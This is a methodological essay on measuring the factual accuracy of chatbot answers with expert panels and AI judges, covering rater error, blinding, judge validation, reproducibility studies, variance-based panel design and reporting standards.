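In an early comparison, SAFE, the automatic claim checker from 2024, matched human raters' verdicts on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If the sample was typical, the raters were wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of 28%), plus any that both they and SAFE got wrong. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the raters were crowd workers, so the result showed little about professional fact-checkers.

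Specialists can do badly too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Each specialist had published at least one first-author paper in the field, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists got only 60.8% of these right, even though they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

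Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The specialists evidently accepted many false claims. Their accuracy on ordinary answers would probably look much better, because most ordinary claims are true. For example, an expert who catches 55% of errors and accepts 85% of true claims would miss 45% of the errors in either setting, but would score 61% on the hidden claims and 84% on answers in which 4% of claims are false.

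Answer keys written by experts also contain many mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists to test AI models. Reviewers were not expected to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The team's later audits found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one reviewer's disagreement is enough to count an answer as disputed. The research lab FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

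In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many revisions fixed only the explanation that came with an answer, which does not affect scores. But about half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass, or roughly 900 of the 2,500 on the exam, had answers that were wrong or impossible to confirm. After the corrections, AI models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had changed.

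Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in their results table gained about as much as its rivals did. A bigger concern is that they used AI models' answers to help find faulty questions. This method tends to miss wrong answer keys that match the models' answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a simpler version with the same weakness. It checked every exam question where at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam.

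Exam questions at this level are harder than most claims in a chatbot's answer, so these error rates do not apply directly to chatbot answers. But they show that approval by a writer and several reviewers is weak evidence that an answer is correct when the reviewers lack the time to check it.

### Checking only one kind of conflict

Wilde and colleagues had senior fact-checkers review over 200 NewsBench claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. They report that the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of cases. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

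The 60% is an upper limit on how often the experts were wrong in these cases, because it includes ambiguous claims, which NewsBench's rule counts as true. Experts who accepted those claims were following instructions. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many of the flags were simply right.

The review also rechecked only those disagreements in which the experts had accepted a claim and the judge had rejected it, so it could show that experts had been too lenient but not that they had been too strict. It did not cover claims that both had accepted, which are probably the majority. If 2% of 1,000 such claims were false, 20 errors would remain in the data with no disagreement to flag them.

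In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), two authors rechecked 100 statements on which GPT-4 with web search had contradicted PolitiFact's fact-checkers. They agreed with each other on 60, and decided that the model had not been wrong in 38. This result is limited because they selected only conflicts and could see the model's reasoning.

### Tone, length and the model's name

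Experts may also share a mistake because they all react to the same irrelevant feature of an answer. A confident tone can make a false claim seem better supported, and a long answer can seem more thorough. An expert who knows a well-regarded model wrote the answer may check it less carefully. Huang and colleagues list cognitive biases among the problems with human labels but do not measure them. Bologna and colleagues suspected that length had raised the scores of chatbot answers but did not test this separately.

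The organisers can control each of these biases with little effort. Splitting answers into claims removes most of the effect of length. To control for tone, they can delete phrases such as "it is well established that" from each claim, but they should keep words such as "may" and "usually", which change what the claim asserts. To hide which model wrote an answer, they should remove the model's name, its references to itself and any distinctive formatting. They can then ask the experts to guess the model. If the guesses are better than chance, the experts were not fully blind.

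A panel can measure these effects by showing the model's name with a random half of the answers. If experts accept about 90% of claims, 400 independent verdicts with the name and 400 without would usually be enough to detect a difference of six percentage points. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,600 verdicts in each group. An effect of two points matters in close comparisons, since the false-claim rates of Claude and Gemini in NewsBench differed by only 1.2 points.

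### When the model knows more than the rater

Blinding does not help experts who lack the knowledge to judge an answer. This problem is increasingly common, as a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows. The study used a test from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), in which a doctor or an AI system reads a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. The test is based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system was right in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

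*의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24, gives a figure of 22% for physicians without reference materials. It also repeats an objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would send such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were simulated, and *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they did not establish any effect on patients. Even so, panels that rate medical answers often hire doctors like these.

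Suppose one of these physicians rated the system by comparing its diagnosis with their own. Both could be right in at most 36% of cases, and both could make the same mistake in at most 17%. The physician would therefore mark at most 53% of the system's diagnoses as correct, although 83% were right.

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still look up whether the test results fit it. Experts should therefore judge the evidence for the model's answer rather than how closely it matches their own. They also need reference materials. The rise from 22% to 36% suggests these help considerably, if the two groups of physicians were otherwise comparable.

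Huang and colleagues tested whether AI could help experts check claims. The specialists first judged the claims alone. When an AI agent disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims again. The hidden tests also had definite answers, and on contested claims an expert might give in to a well-written argument.

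Experts may use AI without being asked to, which can raise their agreement more than their accuracy. Two experts who are each right on 80% of claims, and err independently, agree on 68%. Suppose that for half the claims they both copy the verdict of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Their agreement rises from 68% to 84%, but their accuracy rises only from 80% to 85%. If the chatbot is also the model under test, it will tend to confirm its own mistakes.

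A ban on AI is hard to enforce when experts work from home. It is probably better to have experts record a verdict before any AI help, then offer them all the same tool, from a developer whose models they are not rating. They should also have to support their final verdict with a passage from a source, not the tool's opinion.

### Evidence for every verdict

Requiring experts to cite a source is the most direct protection against a shared mistaken belief, because an expert who has to find the current guideline may discover that it has changed. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built this requirement into a test with 1,913 claims from AI answers to Japanese questions. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a fixed date. They could use only pages from 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of government bodies, newspapers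 and listed companies, and recorded the link and passage supporting each verdict. This cost about $7.50 per claim.

Niwa and colleagues also accepted one annotator's verdict over the majority when that annotator found a passage that settled the claim and the other two found nothing. This is sensible because failing to find a source is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Annotators still couldn't settle 29% of the claims, which is one drawback of restricting the sources.

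Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and both matched the original verdicts on factuality 94% of the time (95% confidence interval 84 to 98%). However, they worked from the passage that the first annotators had chosen, so this tests whether the passage supports the verdict, but not whether a better source contradicts it. For an independent check, the second person should search again without seeing the verdict or the passage.

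Huang and colleagues say that such checks can take hours for a single claim in a research report, so a panel with a limit of five minutes per claim will mostly record what its experts already believe. Organisers who cannot check every claim this thoroughly should at least do so for a random sample, including claims on which the experts were unanimous. If careful checks of 100 unanimous verdicts find no errors, the error rate among all unanimous verdicts is probably below 3%.

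Planting errors is an easier way to test the panel, because confirming that a change made a sentence wrong takes less expertise than judging an unfamiliar claim. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on three kinds of real model failure: bad sourcing, such as citing the wrong paper; faulty reasoning, such as reversing cause and effect; and overgeneralisation, such as dropping a qualifier. But planted errors cannot reveal a mistaken belief that the organisers share with the experts.

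### Validating an AI judge

Careful human checking is too expensive for large comparisons. The four models in NewsBench made about 192,000 claims, which would cost about $1.4 million to check at Niwa and colleagues' price. VentureBeat reports that SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human raters. Many organisers therefore have the panel judge a sample, test whether an AI judge reaches the same verdicts, and use the AI judge for the rest.

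AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. On the scoring criteria in *PanCanBench*, Zhao and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.528 between GPT-5 and the two cancer specialists, close to the 0.518 between the specialists themselves. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from reviews of scientific papers.

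An overall figure like this can hide that AI judges are often worse at identifying false claims than true ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared one automatic checker's labels with those of two annotators who saw the same evidence. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. At those rates, if the checker called 20% of claims unsupported, the annotators would call about 15% unsupported.

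False alarms matter most for the best models. Zhao and colleagues tested their method of finding factual errors on 100 answers and reported a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%. A model that never made a mistake would therefore appear to have errors in about 5.8% of its answers. The lowest rate they measured was 6.0%, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the test's error rates hold for all models, the corrected figure is close to zero:

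(0.060 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058 − 0.032) = 0.002

The corrected rate for the worst model, Llama-3.1-8B, is 53%, almost the same as the measured 53.8%. The 5.8% is imprecise because it comes from only 100 answers, so the test can separate good models from bad ones but cannot rank the good ones.

The validation sample must also resemble the claims that the judge will rate. The scores Wilde and colleagues report for held-out claims imply that their judge caught about 77% of false claims and wrongly rejected about 27% of true ones. Yet in the comparison of models, it called only 0.9 to 4.3% of claims false. That would be impossible if it rejected 27% of ordinary true claims. The held-out claims were presumably much more contentious, so the judge's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

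### When a tenth of the panel's verdicts are wrong

All these comparisons treat the human verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that 10% of a panel's true-or-false verdicts are wrong. This is realistic, since individual annotators in *MiniCheck* (2024) matched the labels they later agreed on together only 85 to 88% of the time.

If an AI judge's true accuracy is *a*, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's, it agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

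measured accuracy = 0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × (1 − *a*)

| AI judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of claims, unrelated to the panel's errors | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong on exactly the claims the panel gets wrong | 90% | 100% |

If the panel mislabels 10% of true-or-false claims, a judge that is always right scores lower against the panel's labels than one that repeats all the panel's mistakes. If the organisers are confident that the judge's errors are unrelated to the panel's, they can recover the judge's true accuracy by subtracting 0.1 from the measured figure and dividing the result by 0.8. They will rarely have good grounds for that confidence, because people and models often learn from the same outdated sources.

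The distortion is much greater for false claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the panel misjudges 10% of each kind. It correctly rejects 45 false claims and wrongly rejects 95 true ones. A perfect judge would flag all 50 false claims, but these include just 45 of the panel's 140 rejections, so it would seem to have found only 32% of the errors. An organiser might then make the judge stricter, which would make it reproduce the panel's mistakes. NewsBench's developers revised their judge's instructions wherever it agreed poorly with the experts, so their judge may repeat some of the experts' errors.

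Rechecking every conflict between the judge and the panel would raise the perfect judge's score to 100%. But the judge that shares the panel's errors would still score 100%, because it has no conflicts to recheck. Distinguishing the two judges requires checking claims on which the judge and the panel agree.

How much an AI judge varies between runs depends on the model. *Rating Roulette* had three models decide three times whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Agreement between runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Newer models may be more consistent. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Switching off random sampling, so that the models gave the same answer every time, slightly lowered accuracy.

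Repeated runs cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, and the model under test may make the same error. NewsBench's factuality judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest false-claim rate of the four models. GPT-5.5 may be the most accurate, but the judge would also be likely to accept any false claim that GPT-5.5 makes consistently. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges and counted a claim as wrong only if both rejected it. This reduces the number of true claims marked wrong, but a false claim goes uncounted if either judge accepts it, and both judges were also among the models they rated. A judge from a developer with no model in the comparison would remove the most obvious conflict, though models from different developers can still repeat the same popular misconception.

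## Whether a second panel would reach the same result

Checking verdicts against sources can show that a panel was right, but another team following the same procedure might still publish a different score. The likely difference between the two scores depends on what the second team repeats.

Repeating the analysis is easiest. A second team recalculates the score from the first panel's verdicts and should get exactly the same number. Having the same experts rate the same claims again is harder, and tests how steady their judgment is. The hardest test, and the only one that measures reproducibility, is to have new experts rate the claims using the same rubric. They may be more severe, have different training or read the rubric differently.

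*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. Suppose one panel scores Model X at 92% and Model Y at 88%, and a second panel scores them at 85% and 80%. The second panel has reproduced the finding that X is more accurate, but not the values.

### Few studies could be repeated

In the ReproHum project, many laboratories repeat earlier human evaluations of language systems, such as programs that summarise text. Teams also repeat evaluations through ReproNLP, a linked series of shared tasks. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for studies to repeat, which started with papers published in two leading venues between 2018 and 2022.

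| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search found a human evaluation with participants | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied to a request for details | 45 |
| Author could supply enough details to continue | 20 |
| Team obtained every detail it needed for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone to repeat the study. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers. When authors replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had changed jobs and not kept the files.

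Belz and colleagues chose six experiments and found flaws in five. In *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz later reported flaws in every experiment they had selected to repeat. These included code that loaded the wrong system's outputs, participants excluded without a set rule, and mistakes in the published numbers. Repeating the analysis would catch a wrong number but not the wrong outputs, because the raters would have judged the wrong system.

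The project therefore now corrects and standardises each study, has two new teams run it, and compares the teams' results with each other instead of with the original results.

The search excluded studies that used highly specialised participants, such as doctors, and any that would cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments, so it provides little evidence about how well expert panels document their work. But it shows that asking authors for missing details later is a poor substitute for publishing them.

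### Two pairs of raters and 300 definitions

The repeats that went ahead had mixed results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, found that repeats often did not reproduce the original scores or findings. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks by coverage, and the results supported the original conclusions.

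The most relevant repeat study is *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025), which concerns factual accuracy. In the original 2022 study, two raters judged whether each of 300 definitions of scientific terms, 100 from each of three AI systems, contained factually incorrect information. In the repeat, two doctoral students in psychology judged the same definitions with the same instructions and could search the internet.

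| System | Both raters found an error: original | Repeat | At least one found an error: original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

The original raters scored the SVM reranker clearly the most accurate of the three systems and DExperts the least, but in the repeat all three scored almost the same. Two earlier repeats of the study measured fluency instead, and in both, the ratings followed much the same pattern across systems as in the original.

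Averaged over each pair of raters, the share of definitions marked wrong rose by about 40 percentage points for the SVM reranker and 22 for GeDi, but fell by about 10 for DExperts. Severity alone can't explain this change, because harsher raters would have raised all three shares. The new raters may have objected to different kinds of fault. They had trouble with incomplete definitions, and the instructions did not specify whether these counted as incorrect. A mix-up of the system labels in either study could also have produced this pattern. Comparing the two pairs' verdicts on each definition would help distinguish these explanations.

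Florescu and colleagues also had two medical students rate the 174 medical definitions, and two physicists (one a student) rate the 42 on physics. Alpha was 0.68 for medicine and 0.79 for physics, compared with 0.47 for the psychologists on all 300. Florescu and colleagues conclude that specialists agree more easily about errors. That is plausible, but the specialists and the psychologists rated different sets of definitions. The physicists' percentages also imply that they split on only one definition, so another split or two would have lowered their alpha considerably.

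Florescu and colleagues measured how close the two studies' results were using a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, adjusted for small samples. Zero means identical results. For definitions that both raters marked wrong, the coefficient was 112 for the SVM reranker, 43 for GeDi and 21 for DExperts. It depends on which definitions the organisers count. If they counted the SVM reranker's remaining definitions instead (84% in the original and 43% in the repeat), it would fall from 112 to 64, although the raters' verdicts would be the same. The difference is 41 percentage points either way, so that difference is worth reporting as well.

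When two repeats contradict each other, AI judges might help show which to trust. Huidrom and Belz (2025) applied several AI judges to such cases. The judges agreed strongly with one another and with one of the repeats, and disagreed strongly with the other. Huidrom and Belz suggest using this as a sanity check, which could identify a repeat that went wrong. But AI judges can share mistakes, so their agreement with a repeat does not prove that it was right.

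### An error that more claims cannot remove

Statistics can give a rough idea of how much two panels will differ before anyone recruits the second one. Suppose *K* experts each rate the same *N* claims, and the score is the share of all their verdicts that accept a claim. If the experts and claims are random samples, then:

variance of the score = rater variance / *K* + claim variance / *N* + interaction variance / (*N* × *K*)

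Rater variance measures how much experts differ in severity. Claim variance measures how much claims differ in the share of experts who would accept them. Interaction variance combines pattern noise and occasion noise.

Only the last two terms shrink as the panel rates more claims. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports a variance of 0.0043 in the physicians' severity. With three such experts, the first term is 0.0043 / 3, or 0.00143. Its square root is 0.038, so severity alone gives the score a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, however many claims the panel rates.

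HealthBench's disagreement rate implies a claim variance of roughly 0.07 and an interaction variance of roughly 0.106. The table uses these figures to estimate the total standard error in percentage points.

| Claims | 3 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Adding seven experts to a panel of three helps more than increasing the number of claims from 100 to 1,000. It would take 43 experts to reduce the error from differences in how severely experts rate to one point.

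The figures would be smaller for a very accurate model. HealthBench's physicians passed about 76% of cases, a rate that allows large differences in severity. If experts accept 96% of claims and severity keeps the same share of the total variance, the error from severity with three experts is about 1.7 percentage points. That is still large compared with the 4% error rate the panel is measuring.

### One panel for two models, or one panel each

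A panel's severity matters much less when the same panel rates both models, because it affects both scores. Suppose an average expert would accept 92% of Model X's claims and 90% of Model Y's. A panel four points more lenient than average would accept 96% and 94%, and a panel four points harsher would accept 88% and 86%, so both would put Model X two points ahead.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
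| Lenient panel | 96% | 94% |
| Harsh panel | 88% | 86% |

Both panels put X two points ahead. But if the harsh panel rates only X and the lenient panel rates only Y, Y appears to be six points ahead. In symbols, with *s* for a panel's average severity in points:

- same panel: (*X* − *s*) − (*Y* − *s*) = *X* − *Y*
- different panels: (*X* − *s*₁) − (*Y* − *s*₂) = *X* − *Y* + (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

A team makes the second kind of comparison whenever it compares its own score for a new model with a score that other experts gave an older one. With HealthBench's rater variance and three experts on each panel, the extra term has a standard error of 5.4 points. If the two models were equally accurate, about one comparison in 20 would show a gap of more than 10.5 points, even if the panels rated unlimited claims.

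A panel's severity cancels out of the comparison only if it shifts both scores by the same amount, and near the top of the scale it often won't. If a lenient panel overlooks half of all errors, X's measured error rate falls from 8% to 4% and Y's from 10% to 5%, so the gap shrinks from two points to one. Experts may also be harsher on one model's writing style. Rating more claims does not remove this effect, because the same experts react to the style every time. The formula would need another term for it, divided by *K* but not by *N*.

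Organisers who must use a second panel can have it re-rate something the first panel rated. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes an evaluation of plain-language versions of biomedical abstracts. The second round had different annotators, so the organisers included the best system from the first round as a point of reference. If the new panel scores that system three points lower, it probably scores the other systems about three points lower than the first panel would have. One system gives only a rough correction, since the panels may differ more on some systems than on others.

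### How many experts each claim needs

A panel that publishes a verdict on every claim, perhaps as an answer key for testing AI judges, needs each of those verdicts to be repeatable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* experts' ratings from *r*, the reliability of one expert's:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The NewsBench experts' alpha on held-out factual claims was 0.39. For true-or-false verdicts, alpha is close to the single-rater intraclass correlation used in the formula.

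| Experts per claim | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.86 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 therefore takes seven experts per claim. In this setting, reliability is also the expected correlation between two panels of the same size, so if two panels of seven rated the same claims, the shares of experts accepting each claim would correlate at about 0.82.

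The number of experts needed depends heavily on how closely individual raters agree. A panel would need 16 experts at the psychiatrists' intraclass correlation of 0.20 for correctness, but three at the veterinary raters' alpha of 0.62 for support.

The formula assumes that the experts are interchangeable, that any two of them agree equally well, and that their errors are independent. If several trained at the same hospital, seven experts may provide no more information than three or four from different places. The formula also assumes that the new claims vary as much as the old ones. The same experts would have a lower *r* on claims that were nearly all true. The formula applies to the average of the verdicts. A majority vote will usually be less repeatable because it treats four votes out of seven the same as seven out of seven.

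### Dividing a fixed number of verdicts

Seven experts per claim would be wasteful if the organisers only want a model's overall score. Suppose they can collect 900 verdicts per model. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated from the variance formula with the HealthBench figures on the assumption that each model makes different claims.

| Experts × claims | Score of one model | Difference between two models, same panel |
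|---|---|---|
| 1 × 900 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 × 300 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 9 × 100 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 30 × 30 | 5.1 | 7.0 |

The best number of experts for scoring a single model is the square root of (rater variance × total verdicts / claim variance), which is about seven here. When two models are compared, the experts' severity cancels out, so it is better to rate more claims. The one-expert design looks best in the last column only because the calculation omits any preference the expert has for one model's style.

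The organisers can reduce the standard error by giving each expert different claims to rate. If nine experts each rate a different 100 claims, the panel covers all 900 and still averages over nine levels of severity. The standard error for one model is 2.6 points, lower than for any design in the table. If each expert rates equal numbers of claims from both models, the standard error of the difference between the models is 2.0 points. However, nobody can measure agreement or find disputed claims when each claim gets only one verdict, so the organisers should also include some anchor items.

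Claims from the same answer provide less information than claims from different answers, because one misreading of the question may make several of them wrong. If each answer contains 17 claims and their verdicts correlate at 0.1, then 1,700 claims from 100 answers provide about as much information as 650 independent claims. Sampling a few claims from many answers is therefore usually better. The physicians' ratings in Bologna and colleagues' study offer some support for this, since correctness scores based on three sentences per answer varied less than scores for whole answers.

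Many researchers seem to choose how many raters and items to use by custom. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers in which people had judged long texts written by AI. Among the papers that reported these numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 items. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If three HealthBench physicians each rated 170 claims, the standard error would be about 4.5 points.

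### When the model or the facts change

A second panel can also get a different result because it is rating different answers. Companies change the models behind their services, sometimes without changing the name. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that researchers admit in their own papers, cites a team that used GPT-4 and warned that changes to the service might make its results hard to reproduce. Answers can also change with the instructions a developer adds before the user's question, the model's access to web search and the setting that controls random variation.

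Even without such changes, a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which Full Fact staff annotated by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current. Several models also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

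A panel that rates one answer to each question can easily miss how much a chatbot's answers vary from day to day. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering each of 22 questions correctly on any given day. With one answer per question, its score would have a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, even if the experts never made a mistake. With ten independent answers per question, the standard error would fall to 2.7 points.

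Choosing among the answers can distort the score far more. If researchers generated three answers to each question and kept the best, this chatbot would score 99% instead of 80%. A second team that took the first answer each time would seem to have failed to reproduce the result.

Facts change as well, so a second panel has to judge the claims as of the same date as the first. It also needs to see the sources as they were on that date, because web pages may have changed or disappeared since.

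How to handle these changes depends on what the second team wants to know. To test the panel, it should give new experts the saved answers, the original date and the archived sources. To test whether the model is still as accurate, it should collect new answers. A team that uses new experts and new answers together can't tell whether a different score comes from the experts or the model. It could separate the two by having the new panel also rate a sample of the old answers.

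### What studies leave out

Published studies rarely contain enough detail for either test. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 items that would help others repeat a human evaluation. They thought most studies should report 15 or 16, because some items do not always apply. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13. About half included the guidelines given to raters, and about half of those with more than one rater reported how much the raters agreed. The reviewers gave credit for any mention of an item, so the real gaps are probably larger.

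They also include a paragraph about their own study to show how briefly authors can report the essentials. That paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The difference does not affect their conclusions, but readers would have to recalculate agreement from the individual labels to resolve it.

Health studies have similar problems. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged answers from language models. Of the 68 that clearly described their panels, 47 had five raters or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. Five of the 71 did not define the qualities that the raters judged. Definitions in other studies conflicted, so "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Only eight studies checked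 whether a model gave consistent answers to a repeated question, and only four explicitly judged whether its information was up to date.

Bologna and colleagues counted 14 earlier studies in which experts rated medical answers. Four reported how much the experts agreed, and only one released the ratings. Nobody outside the original research teams can repeat even the analysis for the other 13.

A study can report its methods fully and still be biased, for example if its experts knew which model wrote each answer. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a form, AQAT:RoB, for judging the risk of bias in studies of medical chatbots. The form lists nine possible sources of bias across the questions, the reference answers, the model's answers, the evaluators and the outcomes. The reader rates each source as low, high or unclear risk, and chooses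 "unclear" if the study omits the necessary details.

Four physicians with no training in using the form tested it on 16 studies, with two physicians judging each study. They agreed on 86% of ratings (kappa 0.70). They agreed least about how researchers had chosen which of a model's answers to assess (69%, kappa 0.30), a part of the form that Ye and colleagues call experimental. Reviewers would use that part to detect a team keeping only the best of three answers, so authors should state clearly how they chose the answers they assessed.

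Technical details need the same care. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose a reporting standard for evaluations of complex AI systems. It covers the prompts, the settings of any AI judge, snapshots of retrieved documents and records of intermediate steps.

### What to publish

A second team needs the following to repeat a panel's work and find out why its own result differs:

- the questions, how the organisers chose them, and the full text of every answer
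- the exact model version, the date of each answer, all prompts and settings, whether the model could search the web, how many answers it gave to each question, and how the organisers chose among them
- the list of claims, the method of extracting them, and the number of sentences dropped, with reasons
- the final rubric with its examples, the changes made after each practice round, and the date on which the organisers froze it
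- the number of experts, their fields, qualifications and workplaces (in broad terms if details would identify them), and how the organisers recruited, trained and paid them
- screenshots or code for the rating interface, the time allowed, the order of items, what the experts knew about the source of each answer, and the rules on using AI
- the date as of which the experts judged the claims, with a link and supporting passage for each verdict, and archived copies of the sources where copyright allows
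- a table of who rated what, with a code for each expert and every verdict and reason, including first verdicts, verdicts after discussion, and repeated ratings
- the raw counts of agreement and disagreement, the coefficients chosen in advance, and each expert's acceptance rate
- seed questions, or the instructions for writing them if the organisers must keep the questions secret, and the rules for turning scores into weights
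- the prompts, version and settings of any AI judge, with its error rates on true and false claims separately
- the analysis plan with its date, the code that produces the published score from the verdicts, and every exclusion or departure from the plan
- the funding and any ties between the organisers or experts and the developers of the models

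## A worked design for a panel from several fields

A panel that covers several fields could publish its whole procedure and still have the wrong people judging the claims. Matching each claim to specialists in its field makes recruiting harder, and there is less evidence than one might expect that it improves verdicts. Also, if doctors see only medical claims and lawyers only legal ones, nobody can tell whether the lawyers are stricter or the models are worse at law.

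### Rating within one's specialty

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* tested whether physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty and found no effect (coefficient 0.012, p = 0.40). The odds of disagreement were about 1% higher within a specialty, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% lower to 4% higher. At face value, that interval would rule out any useful reduction in disagreement.

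However, the physicians' real specialties were unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign a specialty to each question, then assumed that each physician practised whichever specialty came up most often among their other cases. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. Family and internal medicine made up 41% of the questions, so a cardiologist who received many general questions could have been classed as a family doctor.

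Such mislabelling can hide a real effect. Suppose matching lowers the rate of disagreement by four percentage points, but only 60% of the cases labelled as matches are real matches, and 40% of the cases labelled as non-matches are too. The measured difference would then be only 0.8 points. The test also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and specialists might be right more often without agreeing more often.

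*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used specialties from a national registry to match 149 American physicians to questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models, and on average preferred OpenEvidence's for accuracy. In an earlier study with no known matching, 12 physicians had favoured the general models on several qualities. Matching might explain the reversal, but the studies also used different questions and rating methods, and OpenEvidence ran the newer survey.

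Matching did not produce close agreement either. Two physicians who compared the same answers gave ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time, but two people choosing at random would do so 52% of the time. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for accuracy and three other qualities, and was 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

### Two panels of specialists

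In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, for a test of AI medical advice. The physicians judged 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, in 100 cases from ten specialties. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The three scores fell within a three-point span for 95.5% of actions, but this figure appears to leave out actions of uncertain value, where physicians would probably disagree most.

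An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, and was otherwise rated one level lower. This prevents one alarmed physician from deciding the rating alone, but it also misses some severe harms. If each physician recognises a severe harm 80% of the time, and they err independently, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time. With five physicians the figure would be 33%, so a team that uses the same rule with a larger panel will report fewer severe errors.

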